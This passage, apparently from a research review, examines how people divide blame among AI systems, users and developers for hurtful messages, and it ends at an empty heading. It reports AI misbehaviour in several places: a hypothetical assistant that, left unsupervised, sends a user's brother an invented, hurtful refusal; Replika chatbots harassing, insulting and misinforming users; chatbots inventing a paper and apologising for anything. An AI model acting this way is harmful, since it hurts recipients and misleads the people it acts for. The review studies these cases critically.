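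It may also be hard to change people's minds about a machine's autonomy by explaining how it works. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, told some participants that a hospital's AI had learned, without explicit rules from its developer, which patients to treat first. This barely changed how much control people thought the developer had, and it had no clear effect on blame. An AI that decides to rob a bank is easier to picture than one that learns without explicit rules. A technical explanation from the app company might likewise do little to change whom the brother blames, but one failed attempt is weak evidence.

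### Do people really think the machine knew?

People often talk about machines as if they had minds, a habit the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance". Saying that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes is quicker than describing its sensors and software. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, suspect that this habit leads people to blame machines. They consider that people might blame a robot automatically but admit on reflection that it did not really know anything, or might sincerely believe that it knew.

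In one experiment, 513 Americans read a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. In half of the versions, Jarvis knew about the pollution. The outcome also varied. In half of the versions, a dry season made many people ill, and in the rest, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated wrongness, blame, knowledge and desire from 1 to 7.

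Participants thought the act much more wrong, and blamed Jarvis much more, if Jarvis knew about the pollution. No other factor had nearly as large an effect. They judged the act about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot did it, but blamed the robot somewhat less.

Stuart and Kneer then asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew, "knew" (in quotation marks), had information, or was aware that the groundwater would be polluted. Participants treated the four wordings much the same for the robot as for the human and the company. They did not prefer the quotation marks or "had information" for the robot, as they should have if they were only speaking loosely about it.

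This evidence is weaker than it looks. Half of the participants had just read "Jarvis knows this", so they may have been repeating the story when they agreed that the robot knew. Participants also rated each wording on its own scale, so they could agree that the robot "had information" and still say that it "knew". The question about desire is a better test because the story never mentions what Jarvis wanted. On average, participants denied that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, whether Jarvis was a robot, a company or a person.

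Another experiment, by Kneer alone, dealt with lying, which is closer to the subject of messages. According to Stuart and Kneer's summary, participants were as willing to say that a robot had lied and meant to deceive as they were to say this of a human, and they blamed both to similar degrees. Ordinary speakers therefore seem less strict about what counts as an assertion than the philosophers who deny that a machine can assert anything.

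Averages can also hide a split between people who think a machine can deserve blame and people who find the idea absurd. Stuart and Kneer report that in several experiments by Malle and his colleagues, roughly 60 to 70% of participants felt comfortable blaming artificial agents. Lima and colleagues found both views in the reasons people gave for their ratings. Some wrote that "the system is to blame" and blamed the AI about as much as its developer and user. A smaller group wrote things like "blame cannot be assigned to software" and gave the AI almost no blame. Individual ratings varied widely in Carro and Lagnado's study, so their mean of 47 for the AI that followed Henry's orders doesn't imply that the typical participant thought it was half to blame.

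Stuart and Kneer also unexpectedly found that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas humans usually get more blame when the outcome is bad. They favour the explanation that people look harder for a responsible human once there are victims. If they are right, people would readily blame Dana's assistant if her brother laughed the message off, but would turn to Dana or the app company if it deeply hurt him.

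The evidence for this idea is fragile. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not know (p = 0.078). Lima and colleagues found the opposite in two larger comparisons, in which participants blamed a hospital's AI slightly more if the patient died than if she got her medicine.

### What a name and a hobby do to blame

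Companies that sell companion chatbots give them names, faces and personalities. Joo tested in three studies whether such details affect whom people blame when an AI system behaves badly.

In the first study, 180 participants each read three of five scenarios based on real incidents. In one, a university's AI prioritizes high-status people for COVID-19 vaccines. After each scenario, participants rated how far the AI could plan, decide and feel, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, they tended to assign about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3 fewer to the company. The AI's share was much more strongly linked to its perceived ability to feel than to its perceived ability to plan and decide. But the study only measured a correlation, and people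 who already wanted to blame the AI may have been more likely to see a mind in it.

The second study varied the description of the AI. Some of its 163 participants read about a plain program, while others read about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. This time, participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7. The personal details raised the AI's rating by about two thirds of a point. The ratings for the company, programmer and government did not fall, and if anything rose slightly.

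In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some were told that the AI was called "Tony", likes playing the guitar and "can make intentional decisions". Participants again divided 100% of the blame. Tony got a larger share than the unnamed AI, and the company got a smaller share when the AI was Tony.

So the company benefited when participants had to divide the blame, but not when they rated each party separately. This could happen even if nobody thought any better of the company. Suppose that $b_i$ is the blame someone would give party $i$ on its own scale, and that they divide 100% in proportion to these ratings. Each party's share is then

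$$s_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

Now suppose that the human details raise the AI's rating from 2 to 4 and leave everyone else's alone:

| Party | Rating, plain AI | Share | Rating, humanlike AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2 | 20% | 4 | 33% |
| Company | 6 | 60% | 6 | 50% |
| Programmer | 2 | 20% | 2 | 17% |

The company's share falls from 60% to 50%, although this imaginary participant blames it as much as before. Its share would fall to 52% even if its rating rose to 6.5. The company loses more percentage points than the programmer because it started with a larger share. Real participants may not do this arithmetic, but when the shares must total 100%, raising one party's share leaves less for the others.

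Separate ratings seem better for judging who is at fault. Blame is not a fixed amount, and if Dana and the app company were both careless, her brother can be fully angry with both. Dividing blame is more realistic when something is limited, such as the money for compensation or the time an injured person has for complaints. If the brother has the energy for only one letter of complaint, a charming assistant could spare the company that letter even if he thinks no better of the company.

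Some caution is needed about the size of these effects. In the third study, Joo used one-tailed tests, which reach significance more easily because they look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, the p-values for the AI and the company would both be about 0.09, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The personal details also convinced few people that Tony had a mind. Tony's average score for perceived mind was 3.0 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for the unnamed AI. In all three studies, people blamed the AI less than the humans, so giving an AI a persona falls far short of clearing the humans of blame.

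Apparent intelligence may matter as well as personality. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Stuart and Kneer's experiment with 347 people, found that participants shifted more blame from the human user to the AI the more sophisticated the AI was.

Designers often combine personality with emotional language, and people may infer one mental capacity from another. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, from autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Across four experiments, 2,702 participants read about an invented office assistant called Corion. In the first, Corion either could or could not start tasks and change its own goals. In the second, it either had moods and sensations or had none. The other two combined the descriptions.

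Participants inferred much more about Corion than they had read. The description of its independence raised their ratings of its capacity to feel by about 30 points out of 100. The description of its feelings raised their ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points, even though it included nothing about Corion making decisions. Across the four experiments, sentience increased perceived autonomy more than autonomy increased perceived sentience.

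That could matter for companion chatbots. A chatbot that writes "I missed you" appears to have feelings, and its user may conclude that it also chooses what to say. Since Carro and Lagnado's participants gave more blame to an AI that made its own choice, such a chatbot might attract more blame for a cruel remark than a plain-spoken one would. But this puts together results from different experiments, and Pauketat and colleagues did not measure blame. (Corion's boss does blame it for a mistake in the story, but they did not ask whether participants agreed.)

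### What changes when the developer appears

Many of these stories leave out the developer or keep it in the background. Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their bank story and asked 160 new participants to rate Henry, the AI and the developer separately. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could plan attacks on banks, but the company had released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not done enough testing, and Henry had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously.

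When the AI chose to hack, the negligent developer got the most blame, with a mean rating of 82, compared with 68 for the AI and 36 for Henry. In the earlier study without a developer, Henry had got 50 and the AI 74, but only the drop in Henry's rating was statistically significant. When Henry ordered the hacking himself, the developer got 78 but Henry's blame stayed at about 87, which makes sense because a company's carelessness does not excuse someone who set out to rob a bank.

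Dana resembles the shopper, since she also left an AI unsupervised while she did something else. If people judged her as they judged Henry, she would not become a moral crumple zone. But participants knew exactly what the developer had failed to do, whereas Dana's brother and his family would not know what tests the developer or the app company had run.

The fall from 50 to 36 may also be partly due to a difference in wording. The scenario without a developer included the detail that Henry wanted the money for his own political campaign, and the scenario with a developer left this out. Carro and Lagnado's first study, with 50 participants, had neither the campaign nor the developer, and Henry's mean blame rating was 45. The rating with a developer was only 9 points lower than that, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size.

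Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human actor to the story affects blame for the other humans but not for the AI. Their fifth study complicates this. It added no new person and only described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, Henry, the user, received a blame rating of 28, while the model received 70 and the tool 79. Describing an AI's components may therefore reduce a user's blame as much as revealing a company's negligence does, which gives users a reason to describe their software in detail when they apologise for it.

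Lima and colleagues ran three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, on whom people mention when they explain their judgments about an AI's decision. In the first, a firm's AI rejects a job applicant, and in the other two, a hospital's AI decides that a patient is not an urgent case. Participants rated the AI, its developer and its user (the firm or hospital), and explained their ratings in their own words. Between 37 and 44% mentioned the developer or user when they explained their rating of the AI. In every study, these people blamed the AI less than the other participants did.

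People who mentioned the developer may have blamed the AI less because of their general view of machines, since those who see AI as a mere tool are likely both to mention its makers and to excuse it. This is more likely than the explanation that being reminded of the developer reduces blame. Participants were not assigned to think about the developer, and when Carro and Lagnado did present people with one, blame for the AI hardly changed. The result is also partly circular, because someone who explains a low rating by writing that "AI was developed by humans" is giving the reason for that rating.

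Lima and colleagues directly varied the reason the AI gave for its decision and, in the hospital stories, whether Taylor died. A sexist or racist reason clearly raised blame for the developer and somewhat raised it for the user, but barely affected blame for the AI. Taylor's death mainly raised blame for the hospital. This division makes sense because developers have more control over how a system decides, and users have more control over where it can do damage. The results also suggest that a bad motive increases blame for the people behind a machine more than for the machine. If Dana's assistant had added an insulting reason for turning her brother away, readers might have become angrier with the company that built it.

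Blaming the AI did not clear the developer of blame, either. Participants who stressed the AI's own role in the decision blamed the developer slightly more than others did. When Lima and colleagues asked who was responsible for making sure that the decision was correct, participants in all three studies rated the AI lower than its developer and user. In the hiring study, the AI averaged 2.7 out of 6, while the developer and user each averaged about 4. So even people who blame an AI for a harm mostly expect humans to prevent it.

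### How close the stories come to a hurtful message

Most of these stories are about theft, pollution, medical care or accidents, and hurt feelings could work differently. Stolen money is gone whoever took it, but once the brother stops believing that anybody decided to turn him away, the harm itself may shrink along with the blame. Stories about financial loss cannot test whether this happens.

Some vignettes involve insults. In one of Joo's scenarios, a photo app's AI labels a man's African American friends as gorillas. Stuart and Kneer describe an experiment by Daniel Shank and colleagues in which one of four stories featured a Twitter bot that posted hate speech. Across the four stories, participants usually found the AI less at fault than the human. But Joo's main analysis combined the photo app scenario with others that contain no insult, and hate speech posted in public is not much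 like a private text from a sister.

Participants also judge these stories as bystanders. Joo treats blame as a judgment of responsibility, not as anger. In the second study, Tay's hobbies increased blame for the AI without changing how much people liked or trusted it. Someone who has just received a cruel message may react with more anger and less analysis. Experiments with real conversations, such as Hohenstein and Jung's on smart replies, put participants closer to the recipient's position.

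*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) uses the vignette closest to a hurtful message. Its 298 participants read about a patient who harms herself a few hours after using a mental health service her doctor recommended. She talks either to an AI called BeBetter or to a human helpline worker called Ben. Depending on the version, the therapist calms her and guides her through breathing exercises, follows a script whatever she says, or responds without any care.

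Participants assigned more blame when the response was colder. They blamed BeBetter and Ben to a similar degree at every level of empathy, although they thought Ben was better able to foresee the outcome when he was cold or stuck to his script. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference in blame. The patient also ended up physically harmed, and participants might have judged the case quite differently if the patient had only felt worse.

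The results differed more clearly in how participants blamed the people around the therapist. When Ben was uncaring, participants blamed him more than they blamed the helpline's founder or the doctor. When BeBetter was uncaring, they did not clearly blame it more or less than its founder or the doctor. One participant complained that the founder should have trained the software better before "playing with people's lives". This fits Carro and Lagnado's results, in which the negligent developer got more blame than the AI. People seem to put most of the blame on an uncaring human, but with an uncaring machine they also consider who built it and who recommended it.

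Qiao and colleagues also asked how much empathy the therapist had shown. Participants rated Ben, the human, as more empathetic than BeBetter, the machine, when both calmed the patient and when both followed a script, but saw no difference when both were uncaring. They gave the machine less credit for kindness but judged coldness about the same in both. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue for a similar asymmetry, though theirs concerns what users deserve for generated text rather than how people judge the machine.

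## Experiments on messages between people

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the parts of a car that fold up in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, people protect the machine by taking the blame when it fails. Hohenstein and Jung retell two of her examples. Operators took almost all the blame for the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, although the plant had known filter problems and its control panel gave them a poor picture of what was happening. People also blamed human error for the crash of Air France Flight 447, although the trouble had started with the plane's airspeed sensors and imprecise alarms made it harder for the crew to recover from a stall.

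Hohenstein and Jung studied everyday texting in which an AI only suggests replies. They expected the suggestions to make people trust each other less and hold the other person more responsible when a conversation went badly. Their results suggested the opposite, and people apparently assigned the AI some of the blame that would otherwise have gone to a person.

### Who gets the blame for a failed chat

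The 113 participants were students at an American university. Each texted with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Some used WhatsApp, and others used Allo, a Google app that suggested smart replies. After five minutes of small talk, the pair had ten minutes to agree on how to rank nine people for five seats in a lifeboat.

The partner followed one of two scripts. In the friendly version, the partner agreed with the student's choices and wrote things like "Sounds good". In the hostile version, the partner objected, wrote things like "That's terrible" and "I don't get it", and made sure time ran out without an agreement. The students then divided 100% of the responsibility for the outcome between themselves and their partner, and Allo users could also give some to the AI. Hohenstein and Jung left out 15 conversations with unusual language, which left 98.

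| After a failed conversation | WhatsApp | Allo |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of responsibility | 83.5% | 64.0% |
| Student's own share | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| AI's share | not an option | 15.8% |
| Trust in the partner | 1.92 | 3.04 |

The AI's 15.8% is what remains after subtracting the other two averages. Hohenstein and Jung instead report a trimmed mean of 7.5%, which leaves out the highest and lowest fifth of the answers. They used it because a few students gave the AI a large share and most gave it little or nothing. When the conversation went well, the AI's trimmed mean was only 1.5%, not significantly different from zero, and the partner's share was about the same in both apps.

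The students gave the AI part of the responsibility for the hostile messages, even though a person had chosen to send them and had never used a suggested reply. The students could not see this, and they had some reason to suspect otherwise, because the researchers had taken the partner's lines from a collection of real suggested replies. A partner who answers "Nope. Why?" and "No you don't" may well sound like someone tapping buttons. The students may also have been annoyed by the suggestions on their own screens.

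The drop from 83.5% to 64% looks more impressive than it is, because only the Allo group could blame an AI and, as in two of Joo's studies, the shares had to add up to 100%. Suppose that the Allo users gave the AI its 15.8% and divided the rest between themselves and their partner in the same proportions as the WhatsApp users. The partner would then have received

$$0.835 \times (100 - 15.8) \approx 70.3$$

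About 13 of the 19.5 points could come from the extra option. With 24 students in each group, the other 6 points could easily be due to chance. A fairer test would have given the WhatsApp users a third option too, such as "the app" or "the task", since they might also have preferred to blame something other than a person.

The trust ratings are harder to dismiss, because the students did not have to divide their trust among the parties. Allo users trusted a hostile partner more than WhatsApp users did. But they also trusted a friendly partner more (5.76 against 4.80), when hardly anyone blamed the AI, so shifting blame to the AI can't be the whole explanation. Hohenstein and Jung suspect that the cheerful tone of the suggested replies put people in a more trusting mood.

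This experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because Google has withdrawn Allo and its suggestions were only a few words long, whereas Dana's assistant composes and sends whole messages. Later results are mixed. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, a 2023 paper by Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, reports that suggested replies made people's language more positive, but that participants who thought their partner was using more of them found the partner less cooperative and more domineering. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found a pattern closer to Elish's original one. In their four studies about bank loans, people held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. These results do not directly contradict Hohenstein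 and Jung, since replacing a colleague with an AI is different from adding an AI to a conversation between two people, but they make it risky to assume that an AI will usually draw blame away from its user.

### What an AI label does to an apology

People see thanks and apologies as weaker evidence of a sender's warmth when the message has an AI label. Khadpe and colleagues propose that the label also makes a harsh message weaker evidence of a sender's coldness. If so, using AI might reduce the blame a sender gets for a harsh message.

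They asked participants to imagine planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. In one version, people at a meeting criticise the parts of the plan that John suggested, and he sends an apology. In another, they criticise the participant's suggestions, and John sends a message blaming the participant. Half of the participants saw a note under the message that said "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". (ChatGPT had in fact written all the messages, including those without the note.)

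Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be to do so. From these two ratings, $r_{\text{warm}}$ and $r_{\text{cold}}$, Khadpe and colleagues calculated a signal-validity score:

$$V_{\text{warm}} = \frac{r_{\text{warm}}}{r_{\text{warm}} + r_{\text{cold}}}$$

For example, a reader might give a 6 for a warm person and a 2 for a cold one. The score is then $6/(6+2) = 0.75$, so the message is fairly good evidence that John is warm. A score of 0.5 means that the message does not help the reader decide, and a lower score is evidence that he is cold. Because the ratings start at 1, the score cannot exceed 0.9.

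Among the 119 participants, John's apology scored 0.75 on average without the AI label and 0.50 with it, so readers who saw the label learned nothing from the apology about whether John was warm. The label also moved the blaming message's score towards the middle, from 0.39 to 0.50, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

In a second study, 280 people rated John's warmth directly on a scale from 1 to 7. Khadpe and colleagues added a message of thanks and a boast.

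| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | below 0.001 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | below 0.001 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | 0.40 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | 0.57 |

The label clearly hurt John when he apologised or thanked someone. The evidence that it helped him when he blamed someone is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, AI assistance makes the sender of a blaming message "appear less cold", but the difference was 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. Only about 35 people read each version, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to +0.7. The label might therefore make a harsh sender seem somewhat warmer, no different, or slightly colder. The study does support the conclusion that the label hurts an apologetic sender more than an accusing one.

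The blaming message was also mild. John says he is upset, that he trusted the participant's suggestions and that he is now worried. Readers who saw no label rated his warmth near the middle of the scale, so a label that pulls judgments towards the middle could have little effect. A cruel message would test the label's effect better.

Few readers took the label as a sign of bad character. Khadpe and colleagues asked why John might have used AI and sorted the answers into 145 reasons. Of these, 73 were that he needed help finding the right words, and only 9 were that he cared too little about the other person. Readers did rate him as less competent, at an average of 4.09 with the label and 4.70 without it. They seem to have imagined that he had the feeling but could not express it well.

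Judging someone's warmth is different from blaming them. Dana's brother could think she is a warm person and still be furious about one text. But if Strawson is right that resentment is a response to ill will, the two are probably connected, because a message that is poor evidence of ill will gives less reason for resentment.

Dana's case also differs from John's because she neither read her message nor decided to send it. John's label says that AI helped with parts of his message, so readers would assume that he had done both. Once Dana's brother knows that she did neither, he should learn almost nothing about her feelings from the text, although he may learn something about how she manages her phone. Khadpe and colleagues did not test a message that its apparent sender had never seen.

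### When nobody suspects a machine

These effects depend on a label, which most personal messages do not have. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what readers assume when there is no label. In November 2024 they asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email, always written by ChatGPT, was a long thank-you from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague.

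Zhu and Molnar told one group that Alex had written every word and another that a chatbot had generated the whole message. They told a third group that it could be either and told the last group nothing. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and thoughtfulness. Zhu and Molnar standardised these ratings and combined them into a single score with an average of about zero.

| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
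|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

Participants thought much less of Alex when they knew that a chatbot had written the message. One of them called Alex "lazy and insincere". But participants who knew nothing about the message's origin thought as well of Alex as those who knew that Alex had written it.

The group that was unsure makes it possible to estimate how suspicious people are when someone raises the possibility. Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader's impression is an average of the other two, weighted by the probability $p$ that AI wrote the message:

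$$I_{\text{unsure}} = (1 - p)\,I_{\text{human}} + p\,I_{\text{AI}}$$

Solving this for $p$ shows that readers behaved as if there were about a 19% chance that the message came from a chatbot. For the readers who knew nothing, the same formula gives a number slightly below zero, which cannot be a real probability but suggests that they had no suspicion. Yet 46% of participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else in the previous two weeks.

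In an article for The Conversation, Molnar wrote that people who used generative AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than people who rarely or never used it. Frequent users did judge senders slightly less harshly when they knew that AI had written the message.

Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 other Americans, bringing the total to just over 1,300. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the new examples included texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and that the results were the same. Participants who knew about the AI thought the sender had put in less time and mental effort and that the words reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. Statistically, the lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy fully accounted for the penalty.

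These experiments all used imagined messages that were meant to please or impress. Someone who gets a cruel text may be more suspicious of it, especially if it does not sound like the sender. Dana's brother might also want to believe that there has been a mistake. But Zhu and Molnar's participants thought that people close to them were less likely than the general population to use AI for messages, so people may be especially unlikely to suspect AI in a text from a sister.

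If the brother suspects nothing, he can blame only Dana, because he does not know that the developer and the app company had anything to do with the text. Until he finds out, Dana is in much the same position as Elish's operators, and worse off in one way, because she may not know that anything has gone wrong. If he is too hurt to reply, the mistake may never be discovered. The app company would then receive no complaint and could go on believing that its assistant handles family messages well.

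So whom readers blame can depend on whether they know an AI system was involved. Readers who see only a human name blame that person for whatever the system did. Some of the blame may move to the system when readers know about it, but the evidence for this is thin.

### Should senders disclose it?

Disclosure would let recipients place blame more accurately, but someone who admits using AI to write a kind message will look worse, and someone who says nothing will probably not be found out. Using AI for only part of the message may not help, since Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) report an "AI penalty" both for messages that AI wrote entirely and for those it only helped with. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, also warn that using AI for social tasks, such as writing wedding vows or personal messages, can harm people's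 reputations.

After a cruel message, the sender could instead have an incentive to blame the AI. "The AI wrote that" is easy to say and hard for the recipient to check. If people start routinely using it as an excuse, people telling the truth, like Dana, will find it harder to convince anyone. A notice on the original message would be more credible than a later explanation, because the sender would not yet know that an excuse was needed. It would also have given the brother a reason to check with Dana before drawing conclusions about her.

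It is not obvious whether people think senders owe each other such a notice. *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *British Journal of Psychology*) reports two surveys about tools that change a person's writing, voice or appearance. In the first, 477 people in Britain rated open and secret use side by side. They found secret use less acceptable, rating it 2.72 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.41 for open use.

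In the second survey, each of 765 Americans rated only one kind of use. Open use averaged 57 out of 100 and secret use 54, which was not a significant difference. People seem to object to secrecy mainly when they can compare it with openness. This could lead to honest misunderstandings about disclosure. Dana may never have thought of her assistant as a secret, but when her brother learns about it, he will immediately think that she could have told him.

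The American participants also thought other people were more likely to use such tools than they were themselves, rating the likelihood at 71 out of 100 for others and 40 for themselves. What participants found acceptable was closely related to what they expected to do themselves, and much less so to what they expected of others. Purcell and colleagues suggest that people trust themselves to use these tools responsibly but do not expect the same of everyone else.

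This seems to conflict with Zhu and Molnar, whose participants did not suspect anyone. Timing may be part of the reason, since Purcell and colleagues collected their data in August 2021 and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when most people were guessing about tools they had never used. The questions also differ. A person can believe that "others" use AI all the time and still not think of it when a message arrives from a friend. If so, public awareness that AI writes messages will do little to protect people in Dana's position, because readers have to think of AI at the moment they feel hurt.

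### Apologies through AI and apologies from it

If Dana now wants to make up with her brother, asking her assistant to draft the apology would probably be a mistake. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which participants found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the sender had used AI to write it. The effect was smaller when the AI had only translated the text or corrected the grammar. They also describe an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which a company apologised for a data breach in a statement "generated with the assistance of ChatGPT". Readers found that apology less sincere and were less forgiving.

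The most likely reason is that the sender seems to have made less effort. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, concludes that people react less to the AI itself than to the idea that the sender has outsourced personal effort. This fits Zhu and Molnar's second experiment and the way people normally treat apologies. A clumsy apology can work better than a polished one because the reader can see that it was hard to write.

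The system could also apologise on its own behalf. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people which kinds of apology they preferred from a chatbot. Participants read conversations in which a user called Alice notices that the chatbot has suggested nursing and teaching to her because she is a woman, invented a research paper, or got the time of a reservation wrong. They then chose the apology they preferred from each of several pairs. A rote apology just said "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one described how the mistake might have affected Alice.

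Overall, participants preferred explanations. For the sexist career advice they preferred empathy, and for the invented paper they had no clear preference. Rote apologies ranked last in all three cases, though not always by a significant margin.

An explanation can easily sound like an excuse. After the career advice, the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data. That may well have been accurate, but some participants thought it was avoiding responsibility. Across all the scenarios, about 12% of those who rejected an explanatory apology complained that it made excuses or shifted blame. The app company should expect the same reaction if it tells Dana's brother that a language model predicted the wrong words.

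Participants did not think the chatbot was very responsible. On average, they rated its control over its actions and its responsibility for them at 2.5 out of 7. When they explained their answers, about 39% described it as just programmed code, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use it. Many of them were therefore choosing the best apology from something they did not consider at fault.

The experiment can't show whether any of these apologies repaired anything, because Ashktorab and colleagues did not include a version without an apology. Each apology came with a correction, and Alice always answered "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" She might have been just as satisfied with the correction alone. The earlier studies of robots that they review are more encouraging. People tend to like a robot more and are more willing to use it again if it apologises, and they think it more capable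 if it also offers a plan to put things right. But these are signs of confidence in a product, which people can regain without forgiving anyone.

To decide what a serious apology needs, Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of a "categorical" apology, the most serious kind. He treats them as an ideal, so an apology can lack some and still have value. Several of these features distinguish quite sharply between the parties when applied to the brother's text.

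| Feature of a full apology | Assistant | Dana | App company |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of what happened | Can generate one, but may invent parts of it | Knows what access she gave, but not why it wrote the message | Can give one if it kept records |
| Standing to accept blame | None, if it cannot be at fault | For letting it answer her brother | For letting it send guesses about family decisions |
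| A commitment to do better | Cannot bind itself or change its own training | Can answer him herself in future | Can require approval for such messages |
| Sorrow and sincere intentions | No good evidence of either | Yes, if she means it | Its managers can have them |

The assistant does worst on the features that make an apology more than polite wording. Part of the problem is that it may still write the most eloquent text of the three.

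Chatbots also apologise too readily. Ashktorab and colleagues observe that they tend to accept responsibility for anything that displeases the user, without checking whether the complaint is fair. Adapting Khadpe and colleagues' score shows why this matters. Suppose a reader thinks a chatbot is extremely likely to apologise whether or not it has made a mistake, and rates the likelihood at 9 in both cases. The score is $9/(9+9) = 0.5$, so the apology is no evidence that anything went wrong, let alone that anything will change.

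Dana's brother would learn more from an apology from her, because she could have refused to make one. She might have said that he deserved the message, or that what her phone does is not her problem. If she rings him instead and has to find the words herself while he listens, he has better evidence of what she thinks of him than the original text gave him.

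## What chat logs, interviews and surveys show about harm and fault

In most experiments on blame, participants react to a message invented by a researcher. Their answers can't show how often real systems produce hurtful messages, or whether people who receive one blame the same parties as the participants do. Chat logs provide some evidence of how often this happens and sometimes record how users react. Researchers ask about blame more directly in interviews and surveys, though mostly for harm to someone other than the respondent.

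### Who started it

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied Replika, a chatbot that Luka launched in 2017. They downloaded six years of posts from the app's largest Reddit forum, up to March 2023, and extracted the text from users' screenshots. This gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers coded 2,000 of the excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o coded the rest using their definitions. About 29% of all the excerpts contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot.

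| Behaviour | Share of harmful cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Makes sexual advances after the user says no |
| Breaking the rules of a relationship | 25.9% | Changes the subject when a user says their daughter was bullied |
| False information | 18.7% | Calls the French Open a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Tells a user "You're a failure" |
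| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Responds cheerfully to a user who mentions suicide |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claims to have spied on someone with a hidden camera |

The 29% figure describes screenshots that users chose to post, not ordinary Replika conversations, and people rarely post dull chats. Some users had also provoked the chatbot, as in a popular challenge where they handed their Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. Even for screenshots, the figure may be too high. The two researchers found harm in only 454 of their 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts (23%), so GPT-4o seems to have applied their definitions more loosely than they did. The data also leaves out everyone who never posted, perhaps including the people who were most hurt or ashamed, and it predates today's models.

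Zhang and colleagues then sort the chatbot's role by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part.

| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot starts it** | Perpetrator: insults the user | Instigator: brings up drugs and makes them sound appealing |
| **User starts it** | Facilitator: offers to help a user drink too much | Enabler: agrees with a user who praises a Nazi leader |

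The scheme also helps in judging the people around the chatbot, though these names make the chatbot itself sound like a criminal. The user who got "You're a failure" had only asked what Replika had learned about them. That question didn't invite abuse, so any fault lies with the companies that trained and ran the chatbot. When another user couldn't afford a virtual necklace, Replika wrote, "Can I get a necklace? I want one". That message points more specifically to the deployer, which sells the necklaces.

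Users who start a harmful exchange often share the fault, as when someone asks for help with a plan to hurt another person. But a user who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts has also started the exchange in Zhang and colleagues' sense, and nobody should blame them for a reply that wishes them luck. If anything, the user has clearly warned the company that the next reply matters.

Screenshots are also a poor record of who started something. Each usually covers a few exchanges, and the user decides where it begins. An insult that looks unprovoked may have followed an hour of abuse from the user, or a role-play that the user set up. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many cases fall under each of the four roles, so their study can't show how much of the harm users started.

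The scheme also covers only the chatbot and its user. Dana's assistant would count as a perpetrator, because it made up the refusal when her brother asked a question. But the table has no category for Dana, who set the assistant running and wrote nothing.

### Replies to "goodbye"

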